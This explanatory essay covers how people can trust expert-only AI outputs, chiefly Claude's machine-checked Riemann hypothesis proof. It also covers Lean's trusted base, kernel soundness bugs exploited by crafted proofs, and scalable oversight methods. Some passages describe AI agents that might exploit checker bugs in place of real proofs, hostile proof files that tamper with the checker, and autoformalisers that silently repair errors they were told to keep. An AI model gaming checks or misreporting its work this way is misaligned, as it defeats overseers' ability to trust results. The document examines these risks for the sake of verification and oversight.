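# How Oversight Works When Only a Few Specialists Can Check an AI's Output

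## What makes an AI output checkable only by specialists?

AI systems now produce expert-only outputs, which are pieces of work that only a few specialists can judge, such as long formal proofs, protein designs and large bodies of code. Regulators, courts, company boards and the public often have to act on these outputs. They rely on the specialists' word when they do, so overseeing the AI also means overseeing the specialists who vouch for its work.

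In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an output that only specialists can check, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function. The points where this function equals zero carry information about how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line, and an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

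Many people helped produce, check or report the result. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself and afterwards mostly sent it encouragement. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. In a second attempt, which took a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 subagents (other instances of the model, each working on part of the job) and had them referee one another's work. It then recommended that a human number theorist validate the paper. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude to rewrite the proof as code for Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, can accept or reject every step. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument and wrote a shorter note for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Scientific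 American then reported that mathematicians were impressed.

The producer in this chain is the AI system and the company that runs it. The checker is the test the output has to pass, which here is Lean. An interpretive intermediary is a person or body that examines the output and tells others what it shows, as the four mathematicians did. A relying party is anyone who must act on the output but cannot check it, such as the magazine's readers or an official who wants to know how fast AI mathematics is progressing.

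One person can hold more than one of these roles. Alpöge and Furman were intermediaries employed by the producer. Goldston had co-written some of the research that Claude's proof draws on. Such overlap is hard to avoid, because the people who know a method well enough to check a proof that uses it are largely the people who developed it. The paper lists Claude (2026) as its author and attributes both the argument and its verification to the model, while Furman and Alpöge, who re-derived the argument independently, "take responsibility for its communication". Under that wording, the two humans are responsible for how they explained the result, which is less than a journal's readers would expect of an author.

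### Cost, people and meaning

"Hard to check" can mean that a check takes a lot of time or money, that few people can carry it out or follow it, or that nobody has settled what a correct output would be. In practice, these problems can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Machines have done the most to make checking easier, at least in mathematics. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, its GPT-6 Astra model needed another 17 hours to turn the argument into a verified Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone could then run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics. In other fields, how hard checking is depends heavily on what the producer discloses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and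 colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out research and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

A check that is easy to run does not increase the number of people who understand the output. The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026. About 100 gigabytes of memory is enough to verify it, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), while 科学网's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) puts the unreleased prose version at more than 250,000 pages. In fields where no software can verify an answer, people without the training still judge it, but by the wrong qualities. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI's answer to a medical question, which a novice might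 judge by its tone or length and a clinician by whether it got the urgency right.

An output can also be hard to check because it is unclear what "correct" means. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety research, which is judging how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, that is, hiding aims of its own. Spending more or hiring more reviewers does not produce an answer key for that question. A sound result can also be misunderstood when it is passed on. Sanchez and Yu (2026) point out in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that "bias" means a systematic error in an estimate to a statistician but suggests unfairness to a regulator. An intermediary who uses the word to report a true finding can therefore leave the relying party with a false belief.

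| Output | What test exists | Who can run it | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant checks every step | Anyone with a large enough computer | Anyone can read the pass or fail; specialists in the field can say what the theorem means |
| Protein design | Laboratory experiments, once someone has made the protein | Laboratories with the equipment and materials | Biologists who know both the target and the experiment |
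| Large code change | Automated tests that run the code | Anyone with the code and a working copy of its environment | Any programmer can read the test report; engineers who know the system can say what the tests miss |

Ding and colleagues rank such tests by strength, with formal verifiers at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below them, and human judgement and the model's own opinion near the bottom. People can still misinterpret the results of a strong test. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. A-Lab had carried out the experiments, but other scientists disputed its identification of the materials they produced.

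### Two kinds of bottleneck

People who worry about a "bottleneck" of specialists may mean either of two things, the first being that specialists have too little capacity. Sanchez and Yu observe that AI output has grown with computing power much faster than the time experts have to review it, so nobody can check every instance. They describe an algorithm that searched over a billion candidates for combinations of genes behind a heart disease. It ranked the candidates and presented its findings as simple rules that biologists could read easily, but Sanchez and Yu concede that very large pools of candidates still strain the biologists' review.

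The other worry is a trust bottleneck, a single point through which all assurance must pass. If that point makes an error, is overloaded or is captured (its judgement comes to serve the party it should be checking), it misleads everyone who relies on it. A thousand reviewers have plenty of capacity, but they are still a trust bottleneck if they all work from the same faulty reference.

Relieving the first problem can make the second one worse. Goldfarb and colleagues spent several hundred hours interviewing experts, turned the experts' reasoning into written standards, and calibrated AI judges to apply those standards on their own. In a test on the neutrality of AI answers about the news, the judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. This greatly increases how much can be checked, but a small internal group drafts the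 standards. Outside experts test and refine them, but a mistake that survived would recur in every verdict. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same problem in safety assessments, where an assessor becomes overconfident by treating research results that share a source of error as independent confirmations.

### Believing what one cannot check

Philosophers have long asked whether it is reasonable to believe a claim like the 67.2% on these terms. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with the many things Hardwig believed without possessing the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needed rebuilding. He argued that person B can rationally believe a proposition if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if B has never made the inquiry, lacks the talent ever to make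 it, and would not understand A's reasons on hearing them. Otherwise, Hardwig argued, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. He added that someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Experts also rely on other experts. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things vicariously or only the community as a whole knows them.

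On Hardwig's account, someone who believes a claim on an expert's word has reasons to trust the expert, but those reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this and rejects the idea that someone who believes on testimony has no evidence. Hardwig's requirement that a chain of deference end with someone who holds the evidence matters more here than that dispute. When no human has read a proof from end to end, the chain ends with a machine's verdict and whatever reasons people have to trust the machine.

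Hardwig also argued that a layperson cannot rationally overrule an expert on the substance, but may refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. These objections count for more from a layperson than from a peer, because a peer can test a biased colleague's argument and find the flaw. Someone relying on a specialist can therefore reasonably ask who pays the specialist, even if they cannot follow the mathematics.

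Economists have studied the same problem between buyers and sellers. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts credence goods with clothes, which a buyer can inspect before buying, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples of credence goods. The expert can do too little, do too much, or charge for work never done, and the customer may not notice. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

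A specialist's review of an AI output is itself a credence good. A board that commissions a review of AI-written software cannot tell from the reviewer's letter whether the reviewer spent a month on the code or an afternoon. A driver can ask a mechanic for the replaced part as proof that the work was done, but a driver who knows nothing about engines still cannot tell whether the car needed it. A Lean file similarly proves that a valid derivation exists, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have an incentive to be honest only under certain conditions, one of which is that the customer can verify the service or hold the expert liable for a bad result. A board may be unable to do either when a specialist vouches for an AI's code.

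### Where scalable oversight fits

Scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research that addresses problems close to this one, studies methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions from the field's history. The 2016 definition concerns making good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022, the emphasis had shifted to systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Outputs that only specialists can check involve both the shortage of human attention in the earlier definition and the shortage of human ability in the later one.

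*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main oversight methods. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a human judges the arguments instead of the task. Recursive reward modelling uses layers of trained evaluators and ultimately relies on human judgement. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of reasoning. The evidence for debate is mostly theoretical, and the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a single step often has a checkable answer. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

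Most of this research asks how a supervisor can judge an AI and takes the supervisor's reliability for granted. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that current protocols assume one human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. If that human is one of a handful of number theorists, the protocol may work perfectly, but a regulator still has to rely on the number theorist's word that the output is correct. Like most people, the regulator therefore has to judge the supervisor as well as the AI.

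A job title is weak evidence that someone can check an AI's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts experts who evaluate individual AI outputs among the people who carry out human oversight, but a company can appoint someone to that role who is unable to do the evaluation, and outsiders may not be able to tell a real check from an empty one. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot perform the check.

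### Is this the ordinary division of labour?

A sceptic will say that none of this is new, since people already cross bridges without checking the load calculations and take medicines without reading the trials. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes science as a network of people and instruments that depend on one another, with AI as its newest part. On this account, individual checks can be imperfect as long as the network catches enough errors, because a later check can find what an earlier one missed. Much of this seems right. It would be absurd to demand that every citizen verify every output, and the August theorem went through something close to ordinary refereeing, only faster.

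But the reassurance depends on later checks, and the volume of AI output puts those at risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity may overwhelm human oversight long before AI work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Inspectors go back to a bridge for decades, but engineers may never look at a code change again once it is in use.

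Bridges and medicines also have a track record. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that experts' intuition is reliable when their field has regularities to learn and they have had long practice with feedback. A structural engineer has had both. A biologist assessing a protein unlike any in nature, or an engineer reviewing a system that AI agents wrote in a week, has experience with similar cases but little feedback on this kind. Their judgment should improve as results come in, unless the kinds of output change faster than the feedback arrives.

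The hardest difference to assess is that the producer helps choose and pay the checkers. Anthropic employed two of the four mathematicians who examined the August theorem, and announced the other two's involvement in its own post. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, any more than a company can audit its own accounts or a drug maker approve its own drugs. Several of them work at Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Hardwig's reasons for refusing to defer support it too. A sceptic can fairly object that companies also pay their auditors, but in auditing and drug approval, laws and customs about who may check whom have developed over decades. A drug maker needs a state agency's approval before its drug reaches patients, while a company with a new proof or a new body of code can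 choose who checks it first.

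## What does a proof checker settle, and whom must we still trust?

A company that publishes a formal proof loses most of its control over who checks it. A proof assistant settles whether the stated theorem follows from a short list of axioms. People still have to trust that the theorem is the one they had in mind and that the software works. That is far less to take on trust than a long argument only a few specialists can follow, but the risk is real, since the proof assistant Lean accepted a bogus proof in July 2026.

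### From statement to verdict

To have Lean check a theorem, somebody writes the theorem in Lean's language, which gives the formal statement, and then writes a proof of it as code. Here is a complete example, the fact that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
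  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement. It takes two whole numbers m and n, assumes that m is twice some number a and that n is twice some number b, and asserts that m + n is twice some number c. The rest is the proof. It extracts a and b from the assumptions, uses a + b as c, and leaves the remaining arithmetic to `omega`, a routine that solves simple equations about whole numbers. If the proof used a instead of a + b, Lean would stop with an error.

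Routines like `omega` are programs that search for proofs. They can be long and have bugs, but they can't declare anything proved. Each has to produce a complete proof in which every step applies one rule of Lean's logic, and the kernel then checks those steps. In this logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". The kernel checks that every object has the type its author gave it, which requires no mathematical insight.

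The steps of a proof lead back to definitions and axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat a collection of equivalent objects as a single object. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks a member out of any collection that has one. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and any gap the author has left in the proof appears in that list as an extra axiom.

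Nobody has to read a formal proof to know that the theorem follows from the axioms. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to every line, and that its verdict holds however the proof was produced. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing any role for expertise and persuasion.

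The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be compared with a human-written proof that appeared the same day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). An expert then has to decide whether each problem is real and whether Masullo can repair it.

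### The trusted base

The trusted base of a machine check is everything that must be correct for the check to mean what people take it to mean. For a theorem in Lean it consists of:

- the formal statement and every definition it uses
- the axioms and the logic, which must not allow anyone to derive a contradiction
- the kernel, which must apply the rules of that logic without a mistake
- the tools that pass the proof to the kernel and compare statements
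- the compiler, operating system and hardware underneath

We don't have to trust the proof or its author, which makes proof checking attractive for AI-written mathematics, where the author may be unreliable and the proof too long to read.

A Lean file is also a program, and compiling it can trigger arbitrary actions, so a hostile file could tamper with the installation that is supposed to check it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate "challenge" file, and comparator builds the untrusted code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's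 package index, a pass guarantees that the code proves the same statement as the challenge, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and satisfies the Lean kernel. Users must then trust the sandbox as well.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London and a maintainer of Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics for Lean. On 12 November 2026 he published advice for people who hear that an AI's theorem must be right because Lean has checked it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, gives four questions to ask:

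1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

A person has to check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles in Lean, but is false because Lean's whole numbers include zero, and setting all three variables to zero satisfies the equation.

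Compiling AI-written code may need hardware that few people own. It also needs care, so Buzzard does it in a sandbox in case the code deletes his files.

A file can contain a theorem with the right name but change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Asking whether the code proves the statement guards against this. Comparator catches such changes, and its "paranoid" mode runs several kernels to reduce the risk from bugs.

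OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Buzzard expected the tests to succeed on these, but for many of the papers nobody had run them yet.

### Fermat in eleven days

Buzzard had by then examined one enormous AI-written proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with Richard Taylor's help on a crucial step. The remaining task was autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents did this between 7 and 17 August 2026. They wrote about 13 million lines, containing 29,511 theorems that the final result uses. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only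 Lean they wrote was the one-line goal. The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early.

Anthropic announced the result in September and asked Buzzard to look at the code. He held a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, which made him well qualified but also a competitor. His own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

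The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* recounts how he then looked for cheating. Besides running comparator, he asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since code that attacks Lean has to do something other than ordinary mathematics. The agent flagged roughly 100 of the 13 million lines. He read them and found that they defined a convenience for writing proofs. He also reported that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's own code and found no soundness problem in the version used. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

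The search for odd lines depended on an AI agent not missing any, so it is weaker evidence than the comparator run. But it shows how little a human has to read once a kernel has checked the rest. Buzzard thought the result added nothing to mathematics, because he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof is correct. He thought it was important because of its speed. Quanta Magazine reported in November that Anthropic could now do the same job in 30 hours.

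### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a harder case for outsiders because it had no accepted human proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had explained Claude's August theorem, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of uncommented code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The code ends in five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

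There was no paper to referee, and no author who could have reliably answered a referee's questions. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and two days later Maier judged that nobody could explain all of it.

The formal statement, by contrast, was short and already public. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in a journal sixteen months earlier, as part of the authors' work on Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The excluded negative numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have always set aside, and at 1 the zeta function has no finite value. Alpöge's final theorem uses this definition directly, so the people who answered the question had not written its formal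 statement.

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled the code and checked it with several kernels. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the time and outcome of each check. He confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University later compiled the code too. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check and tracks later ones in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

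| Date and time (UTC) | Who | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | Sutherland | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| 20 November, about 18:17 | Sutherland | Lean's kernel rechecks every file | All accepted |
| 20 November, 19:05 | Sutherland | nanoda, a kernel written in the language Rust, checks the whole proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 20 November, 21:19 | Sutherland | con-leche, a checker with its own soundness proof, checks the proof and compares the five statements | Accepted, and the statements match |
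| 20 November, about 21:55 | Sutherland | lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, checks every file | All accepted, five of them after he raised a time limit |
| 21 November | Rubinstein | Compilation, axioms, Lean's kernel and nanoda | No errors |
| 26 November | Rubinstein | Comparator with six kernels, on a shortened proof | Accepted after five hours |

On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). In it they certified the theorem's statement and proof as correct and went through Buzzard's questions one by one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, which contains only the raw proof and nothing that can run. Two separate tools had confirmed that the final theorem matched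 a file containing only Mathlib's statement. Several kernels had accepted the exported file, and malicious code in the original files could not have affected those checks.

The certificate came out before the slowest checks had finished. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's default and paranoid kernels were still checking the full export, because they use one processor thread at a time, and comparator needed their results. Maier notes that Buzzard was waiting for that run too. The unfinished checks probably mattered little, since Lean's kernel had already accepted every file separately and other kernels had accepted the full export.

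A shorter proof made the matter easier to settle. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. The next day, all six kernels in Comparator's paranoid mode accepted it. Rubinstein's computing cluster did not permit the sandbox, but Sutherland ran the check inside one and got the same result.

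Alpöge had meanwhile withdrawn the claim that the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had said that the length surprised him more than the claim to have proved the hypothesis. 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reported that the number was a joke and that Alpöge had apologised for it. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) adds that he admitted his code was full of junk but pointed out that it compiles. The joke did not affect the proof, but journalists had reported the page count alongside the theorem, and readers had no easy way to tell that only the theorem could be checked by outsiders.

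### When the checkers failed

In the same year, people found several bugs in Lean. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says the bugs drew attention partly because AI models had become very good at finding them. The other reason he gives is that, as AI-written proofs grew longer, people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls that worry theoretical and says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

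The first of the summer's kernel bugs, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model, was fairly harmless. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that an attacker could use it only from code running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked. The bug did not affect people who used comparator.

A more serious case followed three days after that repair, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, reproduces much of the Lean developers' account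 of what went wrong. The kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but had an unrelated bug. The false step in Kumar's proof was in the part the kernel did not check, and was written in a form that the old nanoda accepted because of its bug.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a bare contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later. Nanoda's maintainer had fixed the other bug a week before. But in the three days between publication and report, anyone who tested Kumar's file with Lean and a slightly old version of nanoda would have seen both accept it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator offered no protection either, because the fault was in the kernel it calls.

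The September bug was of a different kind. Lean could compute the result of one text-handling operation in two ways, from its logical definition or with faster compiled code, and for an extremely large input the answers differed. The security firm Trail of Bits found this while trying out an AI code-review tool. A proof that used both answers could derive a contradiction, which can be used to prove any statement. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* demonstrates this with a very short "proof" of the theorem. The Lean team merged a fix for the more dangerous part about three hours after the report and repaired the remaining mismatch within five days.

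The September bug affected compiled code, not any kernel. A proof can use compiled code only if its author adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean then lists an extra axiom. The Riemann proof was written for Lean 4.33.1, one of the affected versions, but Lean listed only the three standard axioms for it, so the proof could not have relied on the bug. The check marks in Lean's editor do not show whether a proof uses the extra axiom.

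### What more kernels add

When people doubt one kernel, they usually check the proof with others as well. By December 2026 a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena, held 36 checkers. When two of them disagree about a file, at least one has a bug, so the collection also helps people find bugs before anyone exploits them.

How much a second kernel helps with a given proof depends on how the two kernels' mistakes are related. Suppose each kernel would accept one false proof in a thousand. If their mistakes were independent, only one false proof in a million would get past both. The July case shows why that calculation can mislead. Kumar's file contained the one combination that got past both kernels, and a person or an AI that searches for such combinations will find them far more often than chance would suggest. Kumar thought it a coincidence that nanoda's bug had come to light just before,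 though he could not rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suspected that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

Kernels can also inherit bugs from other kernels. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's own kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design, so running both would not have provided an independent check on it. Nanoda handled that part differently, and an up-to-date copy rejected Kumar's file. But all the kernels implement the same logic, so a flaw in the logic could cause all of them to give wrong verdicts.

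Checkers that are themselves proved sound address this last worry. Breitner began work on one in July. His first design justified each step of a Lean proof in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, as it ran, but it was too slow. Its successor, con-leche, comes with a general proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians already assume. Con-leche took just over three minutes on the Riemann proof, while nanoda needed 28. The copy bundled with Lean did not support one kind of definition in the proof and gave no verdict, as a checker should in that case, so Sutherland used a newer version.

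A soundness proof also has a trusted base. Someone has to read the theorem about con-leche and agree that it guarantees what users need. The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but the program that runs is the output of Lean's compiler, so users must trust that compiler as well. Nanoda has no soundness proof, but it is written in Rust and does not use Lean's compiler. A file that both accept is therefore better supported than one that two similar kernels accept. Adding more kernels cannot show that the theorem is the right one, because they all check the statement they are given.

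### Counting the people

Who, then, does an outsider have to believe about the Riemann hypothesis?

For the software, we have to trust surprisingly few people. An outsider can rely on either the team at the nonprofit that develops Lean, which employs 20 engineers, or the people who wrote alternative kernels (Chris Bailey for nanoda, Mario Carneiro for lean4lean, and Breitner for con-leche). Some of them work together, and all of them have some stake in Lean's reputation, but if all their kernels check the same file, an invalid proof will now pass only if every kernel wrongly accepts it.

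We must also trust that someone ran the programs and reported the results truthfully. Sutherland and Rubinstein have both published their logs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say dozens of others have compiled the code. Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, which is awkward because the company that makes it also made the model that wrote the proof. But a doubter can repeat the work without it. Sutherland gives the commands, and the quickest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes on a 64-thread machine, which a university department or a newspaper could rent.

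We must still trust the people who say that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis: Loeffler and Stoll, Mathlib's reviewers, and the experts who reread the definition in November. Volunteers have made it possible to rely on them a little less by combining the new proof with earlier formal work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a whole number's divisors that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Readers need much less mathematics to understand this statement than one about the zeta function, and, according to Maier, Comparator accepted its proof too.

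An outsider therefore depends on at least three people: one to write a sound kernel, one to run it honestly, and one to understand the statement. Many people could do either of the first two jobs, and the outsider could run the kernel personally. The third job requires knowing both number theory and Lean, and a kernel cannot do it.

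## Does the checked statement mean what the public is told it means?

The job a kernel can't do is to say what the checked statement means. Suppose a company sells an insulin pump and announces a machine-checked proof that the pump never delivers more than 10 units at once. This invented Lean file could lie behind the announcement:

```
def Safe (dose : Nat) : Prop := 10 - dose ≥ 0

theorem pump_safe (dose : Nat) : Safe dose := by
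  unfold Safe; omega

theorem pump_limit (dose cap : Nat)
    (h1 : dose < cap) (h2 : cap < dose) : dose ≤ 10 := by
  omega
```

Both theorems are true, but neither shows that any dose is safe. The definition of `Safe` looks sensible but counts every dose as safe. It requires that subtracting the dose from 10 leave at least zero, and Lean's whole numbers have no negatives, so Lean computes 10 − 1,000 as 0. The theorem `pump_limit` has the right conclusion, but it assumes that the dose is both below and above the same cap. No dose meets that condition, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is true but applies to no dose.

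Every kernel would accept both, so someone has to read the definition and the assumptions and notice.

### Finding a proof and translating a text

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that are both called "autoformalisation". In the first, a person has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the AI has to find any formal proof of it, using a written proof as a guide. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text so that every definition, lemma and step of reasoning keeps its meaning. When Lean accepts the code, the AI has succeeded at the first job but may still have failed at the second.

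They illustrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this true claim and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The bad proof says that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. But at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative on that range because (x − 1)² is a square and x + 1 is at least zero. GPT-6 Astra used the correct roots and returned a proof that compiles. A user who checked only that the Lean proof compiled would conclude that the original argument was sound.

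An AI translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning because it keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. A wrong step often won't compile, so the AI tends to repair it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that the system had changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps (18 of 1,038) and 19% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). In 12 cases, the system fixed a student's small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, to get the step to compile, although it was instructed to preserve such errors. This is a problem for teachers, who would most want to rely on the translation where the student is wrong.

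### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations together with a Lean version. Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean, "which all but guarantees its correctness". But that certification covers only the Lean version, not the written proof.

There is little reason to doubt the theorem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains in plain words that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a public collection of Lean statements hosted by Google DeepMind, OpenAI used the collection's existing statement of the problem and changed only details such as imports and notation. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the company that answered the question had not written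 the formal version of it.

Press coverage still lost some of the meaning. The Next Web treated the applied force as the central issue and left open whether a result that uses one fits the official problem. The official text has four alternatives, and OpenAI's result establishes the two in which the equations break down. The article also credited Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster with proving a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, with no applied force. OpenAI's agents had proved that result, while Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the version with a force. The journalist had probably misread a "they" in OpenAI's post, which is not an error a proof checker would catch.

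Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper concerns undoing a derivative. It starts from a smooth function F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and takes the function N⁻¹F, whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. The lemma then bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F by those of F:

- Written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
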